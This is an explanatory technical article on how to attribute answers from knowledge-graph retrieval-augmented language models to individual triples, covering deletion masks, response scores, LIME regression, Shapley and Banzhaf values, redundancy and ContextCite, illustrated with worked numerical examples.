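# Explaining answers drawn from knowledge graphs: attribution by deleting graph components and regressing on the effects

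## Knowledge graphs, retrieval and the question of what influenced an answer

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of the form (entity, relation, entity). The entities, such as people, places or drugs, are the graph's nodes, and each relation is a labelled edge between two of them. Wikidata, the open database run alongside Wikipedia, is a large public example, and companies build private ones. Developers connect these graphs to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, because the knowledge a model retains from training is patchy and hard to update. In retrieval-augmented generation over a knowledge graph, or KG-RAG, a program looks up the part of the graph relevant to a question and passes it to the language model, which writes the answer.

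It is easy to see from the graph which facts the model received, but much harder to see which ones it used. Some recent methods test this by deleting a piece of the graph, running the model again, and using the change in its answer to score that piece's importance.

Four triples are enough for an example:

- (Louvre, country, France)
- (France, capital, Paris)
- (France, shares border with, Spain)
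- (Spain, capital, Madrid)

*LSP-RAG* (2026) defines a knowledge graph in the usual way, as $G=(E,R,T)$, where $E$ is a set of entities, $R$ a set of relations and $T$ a set of directed triples. The graph here has five entities, three relations and four triples. A path is a chain of triples, each starting where the previous one ended, so Louvre → France → Paris is a path of two steps, or "hops". A subgraph is any part of the graph.

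### From question to answer

Suppose a user asks, "What is the capital of the country where the Louvre stands?" The retriever is the first program to run. Many retrievers use embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. In *Ex-GraphRAG* (Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues, 2026), the retriever picks the four entities whose embeddings are closest to the question's and follows edges out from them for one or three hops. It then trims the result with an algorithm that rewards relevant nodes and penalizes the edges needed to connect them. Simpler retrievers score every triple separately and keep the best few. The retrieved subgraph for the Louvre question should contain the first two triples and may well contain the other two.

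The language model then reads the question with the subgraph and writes the answer. Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Knowledge Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation (KG-RAG) with KG-SMILE*, write the two stages as a product:

$$P(a \mid q, G) \approx P_{\text{retriever}}(S \mid q, G) \times P_{\text{model}}(a \mid q, S)$$

The first factor is the retriever's probability of selecting subgraph $S$ from the graph $G$ for question $q$, and the second is the model's probability of giving answer $a$ once it has that subgraph. (The exact version sums over every possible subgraph. There are far too many of those, so the formula keeps only the one that the retriever selected.)

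After retrieval, a system's designer must still choose which triples to put in the prompt, in what syntax, in what order, and with what instruction to the model. Canedo (2026) varied all four in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, using 125 Wikidata questions and six models. Fifty triples took 644 tokens (the word fragments that models read) as plain sentences and 2,383 in a machine-oriented format, yet on questions of several hops neither syntax nor order made a measurable difference. Accuracy depended on whether the prompt contained the path to the answer. When Canedo kept that path and replaced all the other triples with ones from an unrelated question, F1, a score from 0 to 1 for overlap with the correct answer, changed by only 0.003. The study did not test a retriever, since he built the subgraphs from queries known to be correct, but the results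 suggest that most triples in a typical prompt will have importance scores near zero, and that those scores will be accurate.

### Text and vectors

A language model can receive a graph either as triples written out as text or as vectors, which a graph neural network produces by compressing the subgraph. The network starts with a vector for each node and repeatedly updates it using the vectors of the node's neighbours. Another small network then converts the result into a soft prompt, which the language model takes in as if it were a word.

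Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering*, tested two ways of giving a model information from a knowledge graph, as text and as a vector, on multiple-choice questions about Latin American culture. They chose a small model because one that had memorised the facts would have gained little from retrieval. It scored 60.2% unaided, 75.6% with the best-matching triples as text, 86.1% with the graph vector alone and 89.7% with both. The graph structure contributed little to these gains, though, since the vector alone reached 88.9% when they replaced the graph neural network with a plain average of the node vectors and a trained projection.

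When the model receives the subgraph as text, anyone who can edit the prompt can delete a line and ask again, without access to the model's internals. Deletion is harder when the model receives the subgraph as a vector, because the encoder has mixed each node with its neighbours. Kor Sade and colleagues point out that no formula then splits a standard encoder's output back into shares per node. The experimenter has to delete the node from the subgraph and run the encoder again, which requires control of the pipeline.

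Some systems, such as the one built by Kor Sade and colleagues, use both routes at once. If the experimenter deletes a triple only from the text, the vector will still contain information from it, and the triple will look less important than it is. The experimenter has to delete the triple before the two routes divide.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

We can ask which facts the system retrieved, which of them support the answer, which influenced the model, and whether the answer is true. A careful reader can answer the first question from a log of the retriever's output and the second by comparing the triples with the answer. Checking whether the answer is true requires a source outside the graph. If somebody had entered (France, capital, Lyon), a model that followed the graph would answer "Lyon", which is wrong even though the triple supports the answer and influenced the model.

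Influence is the only one of these properties that reading cannot reveal. In the Louvre example, the retriever found (France, capital, Paris), which is true and states the answer outright. If we delete that triple and ask again, almost any language model will still answer "Paris", because it learned the fact in training. What a model can state without the retrieved graph is called parametric knowledge. If the answer does not change at all, the triple had no measurable influence, even if it would look good as a citation.

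*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point using the capital of Germany as an example. Under its definition, a citation is faithful only if the document supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. The researchers tested a model built to cite its sources by taking short phrases from its answers, usually two to four tokens long, and appending them to other documents. When they added a phrase to a document the model had identified as relevant but had not originally cited, the model cited it in up to 57% of cases, compared with 12% for random documents. It seems plausible that the model often produced an answer first and then matched it to text in a document, but the test can't prove this because the added text might also have changed how the model reached its answer.

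For graphs, the best evidence comes from an experiment in which Canedo replaced the whole subgraph with one from another question. Models allowed to use their own knowledge still scored 0.551 on questions they could answer without a graph, and 0.006 on the rest. The instruction also matters, since models given no facts in the prompt scored 0.035 when told to use only the provided facts and 0.299 when told to answer as best they could. The same triple may therefore have a large influence under a strict instruction and none under a lenient one, so an importance score describes a triple's influence in a particular prompt on a particular model.

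Facts can influence an answer without supporting it. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) deleted up to 30% of the edges from fixed subgraphs and compared the answers of 13 systems before and after. Deleting edges at or near the answer lowered every system's F1 by 10.3 to 21.3 points. Deleting edges around the entity named in the question, but not touching the answer, often had little effect, and one older trained system improved by 24.1 points, presumably because those edges had been distracting it. *MissDiag* scores answers against the correct one, so its figures show which facts help a system answer correctly. Explaining a particular answer requires comparing the answers after deletion with that original answer, whether or not it was correct.

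A high rank from the retriever does not imply influence either. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, gave models ten text documents per question and measured how much each document contributed to the output. The retriever's top-ranked document was not among the three most influential in 16% to 77.5% of questions, depending on the models and the dataset.

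### Masks, effects and two kinds of accuracy

In these experiments, a component is an entity, relation, triple, path or subgraph that the experimenter deletes and scores as a unit. The choice of component matters because deleting the entity France also deletes three of the four example triples. A perturbation is one controlled change to the graph, after which the model answers again. It is usually a deletion, although *XGRAG* (Li, Bladinieres and colleagues, 2026) also replaces names with synonyms.

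A mask records a perturbation as a list of ones and zeros, one for each component, with a zero for each deletion. With the four triples in the order above, the mask (1, 0, 1, 1) deletes (France, capital, Paris) and keeps the rest. The response score, written $f$, is the number that records how the model responded, for instance how similar the new answer is to the original. The leave-one-out effect of a component is the change in that score when the experimenter deletes it alone. For the second triple it is

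$$f(1,1,1,1)-f(1,0,1,1)$$

Other methods delete several components at a time, repeat this for many different subsets, and fit a surrogate model, usually a linear regression, to predict the response score from the set of deleted components.

Fidelity is how well the surrogate predicts the response scores measured on the real system, while faithfulness is how well the importance scores match what changes the model's answer. High fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness. If the response score barely moves when the answer flips from true to false, a surrogate can predict that score almost perfectly and still miss the flip. Usage of both terms varies in the literature. Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues describe fidelity as the closeness of perturbed answers to the original ones, and Canedo's "evidence faithfulness" is the share of cited triples that were in the prompt.

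### Choosing the response score

Suppose the original answer was "The capital of France is Paris" and, after a deletion, the model writes "The capital of France is Madrid." Only one of the six words has changed, but the answer is now wrong, so any reasonable response score should register a large change.

Exact match gives 1 for an identical answer and 0 for anything else, so this pair gets 0. But "It's Paris." also gets 0. Extracting the name and comparing only that can fix this, but then the result depends on the extraction. Canedo found that changing how his scorer read free-form answers reversed the sign of one of his comparisons, and he withdrew the comparison as unmeasurable. Exact match also misses any change that leaves the answer the same. If a model goes from near certainty about Paris to a narrow preference for it, the score is still 1.

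Embedding similarity gives a graded score, normally the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of the two answers, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. It handles rewording better, but it does badly when two answers differ only in the key fact. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, changed only the key fact in each of 1,000 correct answers and found an average cosine similarity of 0.91 between the two versions. If the Paris and Madrid answers are typical, deleting the decisive triple would register as a change of 0.09, and a harmless deletion that led the model to phrase its answer differently might register as a larger change.

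Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, reports a worse case, in which an instruction to withhold a study drug and the same instruction with "administer" in place of "withhold" had a similarity of 0.96. His test sets are small. The choice of encoder also matters a good deal, since his best one separated reversals from paraphrases fairly well when both shared the same number of words with the original. Training an encoder on facts helps only partly, since shared entity names can still outweigh a wrong relation in the model that *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes.

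The third option scores the original sentence instead of the new answer. It adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the original sentence's tokens after the deletion. If the probability of "The capital of France is Paris." falls from 0.90 to 0.03, the score drops by ln(0.90/0.03), or about 3.4. If it falls only to 0.60, the score drops by about 0.4, a change that exact match would not detect because the model would still write "Paris". Randl and colleagues hold the original tokens fixed in this way.

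Log-probability looks like the best of the three for this purpose, but it has limitations. It requires access to token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides. It also depends on wording. If a deletion makes the model more likely to answer "It's Paris.", the original sentence becomes less probable even though the fact is unchanged. A score based only on the final name can also miss a deletion's effect. The probability of "Paris" is calculated given the preceding words, "The capital of France is", so deleting (Louvre, country, France) can change it very little. The effect should appear earlier, at the word "France".

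### Before or after retrieval

A last choice is where in the pipeline to delete. Li and colleagues run the retriever once and then perturb the subgraph it returned, so every difference between answers comes from the stages after retrieval. Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues remove triples from the knowledge graph itself and ask the question again. If the retriever runs again on the altered graph, both factors in their formula can change, and the score measures the retriever along with the language model.

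The two designs can disagree in either direction. Suppose the retriever always returns four triples, and the experimenter deletes (France, capital, Paris) from the whole graph. The retriever replaces it with the next best match, perhaps (Paris, capital of, France), and the answer stays the same. The deleted triple gets a score of zero, although the model may have relied on it in the original run. If the experimenter instead deletes an entity from which the retriever starts its search, a whole neighbourhood of facts never reaches the prompt, and the entity gets a high score even if the model made no use of the entity itself.

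The combined effect may be the right thing to measure for someone who maintains the graph and wants to know which entries the system depends on. To learn what the language model relied on, the experimenter has to keep the rest of the retrieved subgraph fixed when deleting a component. Experimenters who delete from the whole graph can at least log the retrieved triples on every run, which takes almost no extra work and shows whether the retriever brought in a substitute.

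## A worked example: from deleted triples to regression coefficients

Most methods that turn deletions into coefficients follow LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* to explain single predictions by text and image classifiers. One of their classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME gave large coefficients to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion.

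Applied to a retrieved graph, the recipe has five steps:

1. Draw a random mask.
2. Run the language model on the masked graph and record the response score.
3. Give the mask a weight, normally larger when it deletes less.
4. Repeat many times, then fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the score from the mask.
5. Read each component's coefficient as its importance.

LIME doesn't need access to the model's internals, so the method works on anything that accepts an altered input, but it takes many runs. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples, which took under three seconds for a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees. Generating 5,000 answers with a large language model would take much longer, and Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, allowed their sampling methods only 32, 64 or 100 runs for a question with ten documents.

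### The regression

Suppose there are $d$ components and $n$ masks. Write $z_{ij}=1$ if mask $i$ keeps component $j$ and $z_{ij}=0$ if it deletes it. Let $y_i$ be the response score under mask $i$, and $\pi_i$ the kernel weight of that mask. The regression looks for an intercept $\beta_0$ and coefficients $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_d$ that minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2$$

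The expression in parentheses is the surrogate's error on one mask. Squaring makes large errors count disproportionately, and the kernel weight makes errors on some masks matter more than on others.

Calculus gives the answer directly, in a form that *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) uses for its analysis:

$$\hat\beta=(Z^\top W Z)^{-1}Z^\top W y$$

Here $\hat\beta$ is the list of fitted values, with the intercept first. Each row of $Z$ is a 1 for the intercept followed by one mask. $W$ is a square table with the kernel weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, $y$ is the column of response scores, and $\top$ swaps rows and columns. The product $Z^\top W Z$ shows how often the masks keep each pair of components together, and $Z^\top W y$ shows how high the scores were when each component was present. The formula needs the inverse of $Z^\top W Z$, which doesn't always exist, and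 this will matter for graphs.

### Two routes to the same answer

Suppose a user asks which city Vela is based in, and the retriever returns four triples about this fictional person:

- $t_1$: (Vela, works at, Orrin Lab)
- $t_2$: (Orrin Lab, located in, Tamsk)
- $t_3$: (Vela, lives in, Tamsk)
- $t_4$: (Vela, plays, chess)

The model can't know the answer from training. Assume that it answers "Tamsk" if it has $t_3$, or if it has both $t_1$ and $t_2$, and otherwise admits that it doesn't know. The response score is 1 for "Tamsk" and 0 for anything else, which can be written as

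$$f(z)=z_3+z_1z_2-z_1z_2z_3$$

The products are what make this example awkward for a linear surrogate, which has no terms for combinations of triples.

When we delete one triple at a time, the answer "Tamsk" never changes. Without $t_3$, the model still has the route through the lab; without $t_1$ or $t_2$, it still has $t_3$; and the chess triple is irrelevant. All four leave-one-out effects are therefore 0, even though the answer disappears when we delete all four triples. An experimenter who tried only single deletions would wrongly conclude that the answer doesn't depend on the graph.

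The same problem occurs with real documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) collected questions about long reports in which the deciding fact appeared more than once, for example in a chart and again in a sentence. They covered the passage that the benchmark lists as the evidence and asked four models the questions again. Depending on the model, 76% to 94% of the previously correct answers stayed correct. When they covered every known copy, only 20% to 53% stayed correct. These percentages are rough because there were only 25 to 32 such answers per model, from a set chosen to contain copies, but the effect is large for all four models.

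### What the regression finds

Four triples allow 16 masks, few enough to run them all. If every mask has the same weight, each coefficient is the average score when the triple is present minus the average score when it is absent. For $t_1$, the model answers "Tamsk" under 6 of the 8 masks that keep it and 4 of the 8 that delete it, so the coefficient is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. By symmetry, $t_2$ also has a coefficient of 0.25. For $t_3$, the counts are 8 of 8 and 2 of 8, so the coefficient is 0.75. For the chess triple, the count is 5 of 8 whether it is kept or deleted, so the coefficient is 0. The intercept is also 0.

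These are sensible numbers. They rank the direct statement above the two halves of the indirect route, and chess last. The surrogate's predictions are less impressive. Since $t_4$ has no effect on either column, eight rows cover all 16 masks:

| Kept from $t_1,t_2,t_3$ | Actual score | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $t_1$ | 0 | 0.25 |
| $t_2$ | 0 | 0.25 |
| $t_1,t_2$ | 1 | 0.50 |
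| $t_3$ | 1 | 0.75 |
| $t_1,t_3$ | 1 | 1 |
| $t_2,t_3$ | 1 | 1 |
| $t_1,t_2,t_3$ | 1 | 1.25 |

For the full graph, which is the case we set out to explain, the surrogate predicts 1.25, although the score can't exceed 1. Its $R^2$, the share of the variation in the scores that the regression reproduces, is about 0.73. The other 27% is variation that no sum of separate contributions can reproduce. It doesn't come from noise or too few samples, because the experimenter has run every possible mask and the model always gives the same score for the same mask.

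Regression does detect redundant facts, but it divides the credit among them. Yuan and colleagues saw this when they tested one of their four models with ContextCite, which deletes passages of text and fits a linear model to the effects. When the fact had copies elsewhere, the listed passage received about a third of the score that such a passage received as the only source. All the copies together received about as much as the single source. A reader who looked only at the top of the ranking could easily miss a fact that appeared five times.

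### Shapley values

A third way of scoring comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley asked in the 1950s how to divide a group's earnings among its members. Imagine adding the triples to an empty prompt one at a time, in random order. A triple's Shapley value is the average change in the score at the moment it arrives:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{j\})-f(S)\big]$$

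$D$ is the set of all $d$ components, $S$ is a set of components added before $j$, $|S|$ is its size, and $f(S)$ is the score when the model has only the components in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$.

For Vela we can count the orders by hand. The chess triple doesn't affect the answer, so we need only consider the six orders of the other three. In four of them, $t_3$ first makes the answer available because it comes before at least one of the two triples in the indirect route. In the order ($t_2$, $t_1$, $t_3$) it is $t_1$, and in ($t_1$, $t_2$, $t_3$) it is $t_2$. The Shapley values are therefore 1/6 for $t_1$, 1/6 for $t_2$, 2/3 for $t_3$ and 0 for the chess triple.

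They add up to 1, the difference between the score with the full graph and the score with an empty one. Game theorists call this property efficiency, and the equal-weight coefficients, which add up to 1.25, lack it. Abbasi and Heindorf (2025) rely on efficiency in *CQD-SHAP*, which explains systems that answer queries over incomplete knowledge graphs. They treat the parts of a query as components, and switch a part from a neural predictor to plain lookup instead of deleting it. The Shapley values of the parts then add up to the number of places the neural predictor moved an answer up the ranking.

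Nematov and colleagues write that interactions between documents violate the axioms behind Shapley values, including additivity. This seems to be a misreading. The additivity axiom says that if we add two response scores, their Shapley values add too. It does not require the score to be a sum over components. Vela's score is not such a sum, and its Shapley values still satisfy all the axioms. An interaction does mean that adding up the values no longer predicts the score for an arbitrary mask. With only $t_1$ and $t_2$ present, the values add up to 1/3, while the true score is 1.

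### One regression, different weights

The three sets of scores look like three separate methods, but Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show in *Explaining by Removing* that all of them solve the regression above with different weights. If only the full graph and the single deletions get any weight, the coefficients are the leave-one-out effects. Equal weights on all masks give what game theorists call Banzhaf values. Shapley values require the weight

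$$\pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

where $\binom{d}{|S|}$ is the number of masks that keep exactly $|S|$ components. With four triples, a mask that keeps one or three of them gets 1/4 and a mask that keeps two gets 1/8. For the full and empty graphs the formula divides by zero, so their weight is infinite. As *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explains, this amounts to a pair of constraints. The intercept must equal the score of the empty graph, and the coefficients must add up to the difference between full and empty. The surrogate then gets the full graph exactly right and makes all its errors elsewhere.

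| Method | $t_1$ | $t_2$ | $t_3$ | $t_4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal-weight regression | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Shapley | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |

All of these rows are correct. A database maintainer can use a leave-one-out effect to check whether the answer would survive the loss of one entry, and here it would. An equal-weight coefficient is the average difference a triple makes when each of the others is independently present with probability one half. It suits someone who expects the retriever to miss facts often and unpredictably. Shapley values divide the whole effect of the graph among the triples, which is what most people expect from a bar chart of importance.

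Database researchers faced the same choice years earlier, with a graph that has three routes from a point $a$ to a point $b$: a direct edge, a route of two edges and a route of three. The query asks whether any route exists. Salimi, Bertossi and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying Causal Effects on Query Answering in Databases*, first applied an older measure called responsibility. An edge's responsibility is $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other edges that must be deleted before deleting this one changes the answer. All six edges scored 1/3, even though the direct edge is the only one that completes a route by itself. Salimi and colleagues preferred to delete edges at random and compare the average answer with and without each edge. This gave 0.656 for the direct edge, 0.219 for each edge of the two-step route and 0.094 for each edge of the three-step one. Livshits, Bertossi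 and colleagues (2019), in *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering*, showed that this random-deletion measure is the Banzhaf value, and calculated Shapley values of 35/60, 8/60 and 3/60 for the same edges.

None of the methods can identify which route the model used when it first answered. A model that used only $t_3$, but would fall back on the lab if $t_3$ were missing, produces the same 16 scores as one that used $t_1$ and $t_2$ and would fall back on $t_3$. Yuan and colleagues make this point about copies of a fact in documents, and it holds for any experiment that records only the answers.

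Running every mask also soon becomes impossible as the number of triples grows. Some of Canedo's prompts contain fifty triples, which allow about $10^{15}$ masks. Randl and colleagues compute exact Shapley values only for small sets of documents. For larger sets they sample, using ten runs per document, so ten documents need 100 runs instead of 1,024, but sampling adds further error.

### What the kernel does

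LIME gives masks close to the original more weight because it tries to describe the model's behaviour near one input. This weighting works poorly when the graph contains redundant evidence. Deleting any single triple from the full Vela graph leaves the score at 1, so the masks closest to the original show no effect.

Suppose each deletion divides a mask's weight by 9. The weighted regression over all 16 masks then gives coefficients of 0.09, 0.09, 0.19 and 0. If each deletion divides the weight by 99, they fall to about 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0. As the kernel concentrates on the full graph, the coefficients approach the leave-one-out effects, which are all 0. $R^2$, now computed with the same weights, also drops, from 0.73 to 0.25 and then to 0.03, because the only variation left comes from masks that cut both routes, and a linear model describes those badly.

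LIME's own kernel is gentler. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) set out the version for text in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*. It first draws the number of words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then picks the words. The weight of a mask with $s$ deletions out of $d$ is

$$\pi=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\,\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where $\nu$ is the kernel's width, by default 0.25. For a graph of four triples this gives 0.87 for one deletion, 0.50 for two, 0.14 for three and almost nothing for four.

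With these settings and unlimited samples, Vela's coefficients are about 0.34, 0.34, 0.62 and 0.14. The last is for chess, which has no effect on the answer under any mask. It gets a positive score because the linear model has no term for redundancy. Under the kernel weights, a mask that keeps one triple is less likely to keep another, so the four columns are correlated. The regression can then reduce its total error by using chess as a rough indicator of how much of the graph is left. Equal weights avoid this by making the columns independent, and Shapley weights avoid it by design.

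A small positive coefficient can therefore belong to a component that has no effect. The sign of a coefficient can also depend on the kernel width. When Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the coefficient of the word "came" in one document against the width, it was negative at about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width.

### A perfect fit that proves nothing

If $t_3$ is permanently removed from the graph, the route through the lab is the only one left, and the model answers "Tamsk" only if it has both $t_1$ and $t_2$. The leave-one-out effects become 1 for $t_1$, 1 for $t_2$ and 0 for $t_4$. Each link in the chain gets credit for the entire answer, so the scores add up to 2 although the answer is worth only 1. Single deletions therefore give too much credit when the answer requires several facts together, whereas they gave too little when facts could replace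 each other. The Shapley values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

Suppose an experimenter with a small budget runs the full graph and the three single deletions, then fits a regression:

| Mask ($t_1,t_2,t_4$) | Actual score | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The coefficients are 1, 1 and 0, the intercept is −1, and $R^2$ is exactly 1. Despite this perfect fit, the surrogate predicts −1 if we delete $t_1$ and $t_2$ together, when the true score is 0 and no score can be negative.

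The fit is perfect because the regression has four free parameters, three coefficients and an intercept, and only four masks to match. It would fit any four scores perfectly. The same is true of any regression with as many free parameters as distinct masks, provided that no mask's row in $Z$ is a linear combination of the others. Repeating a mask adds no information if the model gives the same answer each time. Using the full graph plus one deletion per component always gives a perfect fit, because $d$ components produce $d+1$ masks and $d+1$ free parameters. The regression then only restates the leave-one-out effects, and its $R^2$ is uninformative.

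Vela's result from four masks was fragile. Adding the missing mask, the double deletion, lowers the coefficients of $t_1$ and $t_2$ from 1 to 0.5, changes the chess coefficient from 0 to −0.25, and reduces $R^2$ to 0.79. With all eight masks, the chess coefficient returns to 0 and $R^2$ is 0.67. The added masks make the surrogate a better description of the model, even though they lower its reported fit.

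Ribeiro and colleagues warned in the original paper that a linear explanation may not be faithful if the model is highly non-linear even near the input, and suggested estimating how well the explanation fits the perturbed samples. That check is informative only if there are many more masks than coefficients or, better, if some masks are held out of the regression. Ten extra runs with random masks would have revealed the problem here.

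### Scoring entities and triples together

Components of a knowledge graph depend on each other, although the analysis so far has treated them as independent. Deleting Orrin Lab, for instance, also deletes $t_1$ and $t_2$. A regression that scores entities and triples together may therefore include coefficients that the data can't determine.

Using the graph without $t_3$ again, suppose that the experimenter wants separate scores for Orrin Lab, $t_1$ and $t_2$, but deletes only whole entities, and never Vela or Tamsk because the question and the answer name them. Orrin Lab and the two triples are then always present or absent together, so the three columns of $Z$ are identical. Deleting all three causes a drop of 1 point, so their coefficients must add up to 1, but the data don't constrain them further. For example, (1, 0, 0), (0, 0.5, 0.5) and (5, −2, −2) all fit perfectly. In statistical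 terms, the separate coefficients are not identifiable, and $Z^\top W Z$ in the formula has no inverse.

Deleting triples individually as well makes the columns differ, so the regression has a unique solution, but few people would read it correctly. Suppose the experimenter decides separately whether to delete the lab, $t_1$ and $t_2$, uses all eight combinations equally often, and marks both triples as absent whenever the lab is gone. The coefficients are 0.5 for $t_1$, 0.5 for $t_2$ and −0.25 for Orrin Lab. On a bar chart, the lab would seem to make the answer less likely, even though deleting it always removes the answer.

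The arithmetic is correct. A regression coefficient describes the effect of changing one column while the others stay fixed, but deleting Orrin Lab always deletes its triples too. The −0.25 only corrects for the interaction between $t_1$ and $t_2$, which the linear model can't represent. The surrogate's predicted loss for deleting the lab from the full graph is the sum of all three coefficients, 0.75.

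### Penalties and groups

A common remedy for correlated columns is to add a penalty on large coefficients to the quantity that the regression minimizes. Ridge regression adds $\lambda\sum_j\beta_j^2$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and it always has a unique solution. It gives the three identical columns equal coefficients, because an even split has the smallest sum of squares. With 20 equally weighted masks, half of them without the lab, and $\lambda=1$, each coefficient is about 0.31.

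The penalty alone made the coefficients equal, so they don't show that the lab and its two triples matter equally. More runs won't correct this. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) shows that the ridge penalty in LIME's default settings loses its effect as the number of samples grows, since $\lambda$ stays fixed while the rest of the sum gets larger. For identical columns, this removes only the shrinkage, and the coefficients settle at 1/3 each. With the few samples typically used for language models, even the shrinkage can be noticeable.

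Sparse penalties add $\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$ instead, which sets many coefficients to exactly 0. LIME uses one, known as the lasso, to choose a handful of components, and then fits an ordinary regression to those. If most triples in a prompt are irrelevant, as Canedo's experiments suggest, a sparse regression can find the few that matter with fewer masks than there are components. But it doesn't determine how to divide credit among identical columns. The coefficients (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5) receive the same penalty, so the choice between them depends on details of the software. Covert and colleagues warn that methods which select a few features tend to keep only one from a correlated group, which may mislead users, so a chart that lists Orrin Lab but omits its triples doesn't show that the triples didn't matter.

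Grouping is more honest, because it avoids reporting separate numbers that the experiment can't determine. If $t_1$ and $t_2$ always disappear together, the experimenter can delete and score them as one component, "the route through Orrin Lab". This gives less detail and also changes the scores of the other components. In the original graph with $t_3$, merging the two triples gives the route an equal-weight coefficient of 0.5, the sum of their separate coefficients, but lowers $t_3$ from 0.75 to 0.5. The route's Shapley value is 1/2, compared with a combined 1/3 for the separate triples, and $t_3$ falls from 2/3 to 1/2. The model behaves the same way in both cases, so a statement that $t_3$ is four times as important as $t_1$, or exactly as important as the route, depends partly on how the experimenter divided the graph.

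Groups can also deal with redundancy if they contain facts that can replace each other rather than facts from the same chain. Deleting $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$ together lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the answer does depend on the graph. Yuan and colleagues tried this on documents by having a model search for copies of the deciding fact and then covering everything it found. For the three models they compared, this closed 78% of the gap between covering one passage and covering every known copy. The search should be easier in a graph, where a program can list every path from Vela to Tamsk, although someone still has to judge which paths would answer the question.

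## ContextCite: regression on deleted passages of text

The kind of regression used in the Vela calculation doesn't require a graph, and researchers have developed it furthest for plain text. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a model that has answered a question from an article or a set of documents. Later researchers working on the same problem usually compare their methods with ContextCite.

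### From sentences to scores

ContextCite runs after the model has answered. A program splits the context into sources, normally sentences, and draws random masks by tossing a fair coin for each one. The model then reads the shortened context, but instead of writing a new answer it computes the probability of the original one:

$$f(v)=p(R\mid C_v,Q)=\prod_t p(r_t\mid C_v,Q,r_1,\dots,r_{t-1})$$

$R$ is the original response, made up of tokens $r_1,r_2,\dots$, $Q$ is the question, and $C_v$ is the context that mask $v$ leaves.

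Like the log-probability score in the Louvre example, this probability can change even when a deletion leaves the answer the same. Computing it involves no random choice of words, so the same mask always gives the same score. The model can also score a finished text in one forward pass (a single run of the network), whereas writing a text takes a pass for each new token.

Access is again a drawback, because the experimenter needs the probability of a text that the model did not write on that run, and even services that report token probabilities may do so only for newly generated text. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, describe a related method based on log-probabilities as suitable for commercial interfaces, but that presumably depends on the interface. For fully closed models, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large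 Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) substitutes a separately trained model with 181 million parameters, so the quality of the scores is limited by the quality of the substitute.

The next step converts each probability to a logit, the logarithm of the odds:

$$g(v)=\ln\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}$$

A linear model can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1, as the Vela surrogate did when it predicted 1.25. Logits can take any value, so they avoid this problem. Using them also changes which effects add up. Suppose the odds of the original answer are 1 to 10 without either of two facts, and each fact multiplies the odds by 100. The probability is 0.09 with neither fact, 0.91 with one and 0.999 with both, so the second fact looks almost redundant. In logits, each fact adds ln 100, or about 4.6, and a linear model fits perfectly. But switching to logits doesn't help when a second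 fact adds nothing, as in the Vela example, because equal probabilities have equal logits.

Finally, ContextCite fits a Lasso, the sparse regression described earlier, to the masks and logits, and reports the coefficients as scores. It weights all masks equally, so it is essentially LIME without the kernel. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried Shapley weights instead, the regression was worse at finding influential sentences, especially with few masks.

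In one ContextCite example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression would need at least 99 masks to determine 98 coefficients and an intercept, but ContextCite used 32. Two of the sentences mattered. The logits fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two were present, and the effect of deleting both was roughly the sum of the effects of deleting each.

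So few masks can be enough because of a known result about sparse regression. If only $k$ of $d$ sources matter, and the experimenter deletes each source independently with probability one half, the regression needs on the order of $k\log d$ masks. Doubling the length of the text therefore adds only a few masks.

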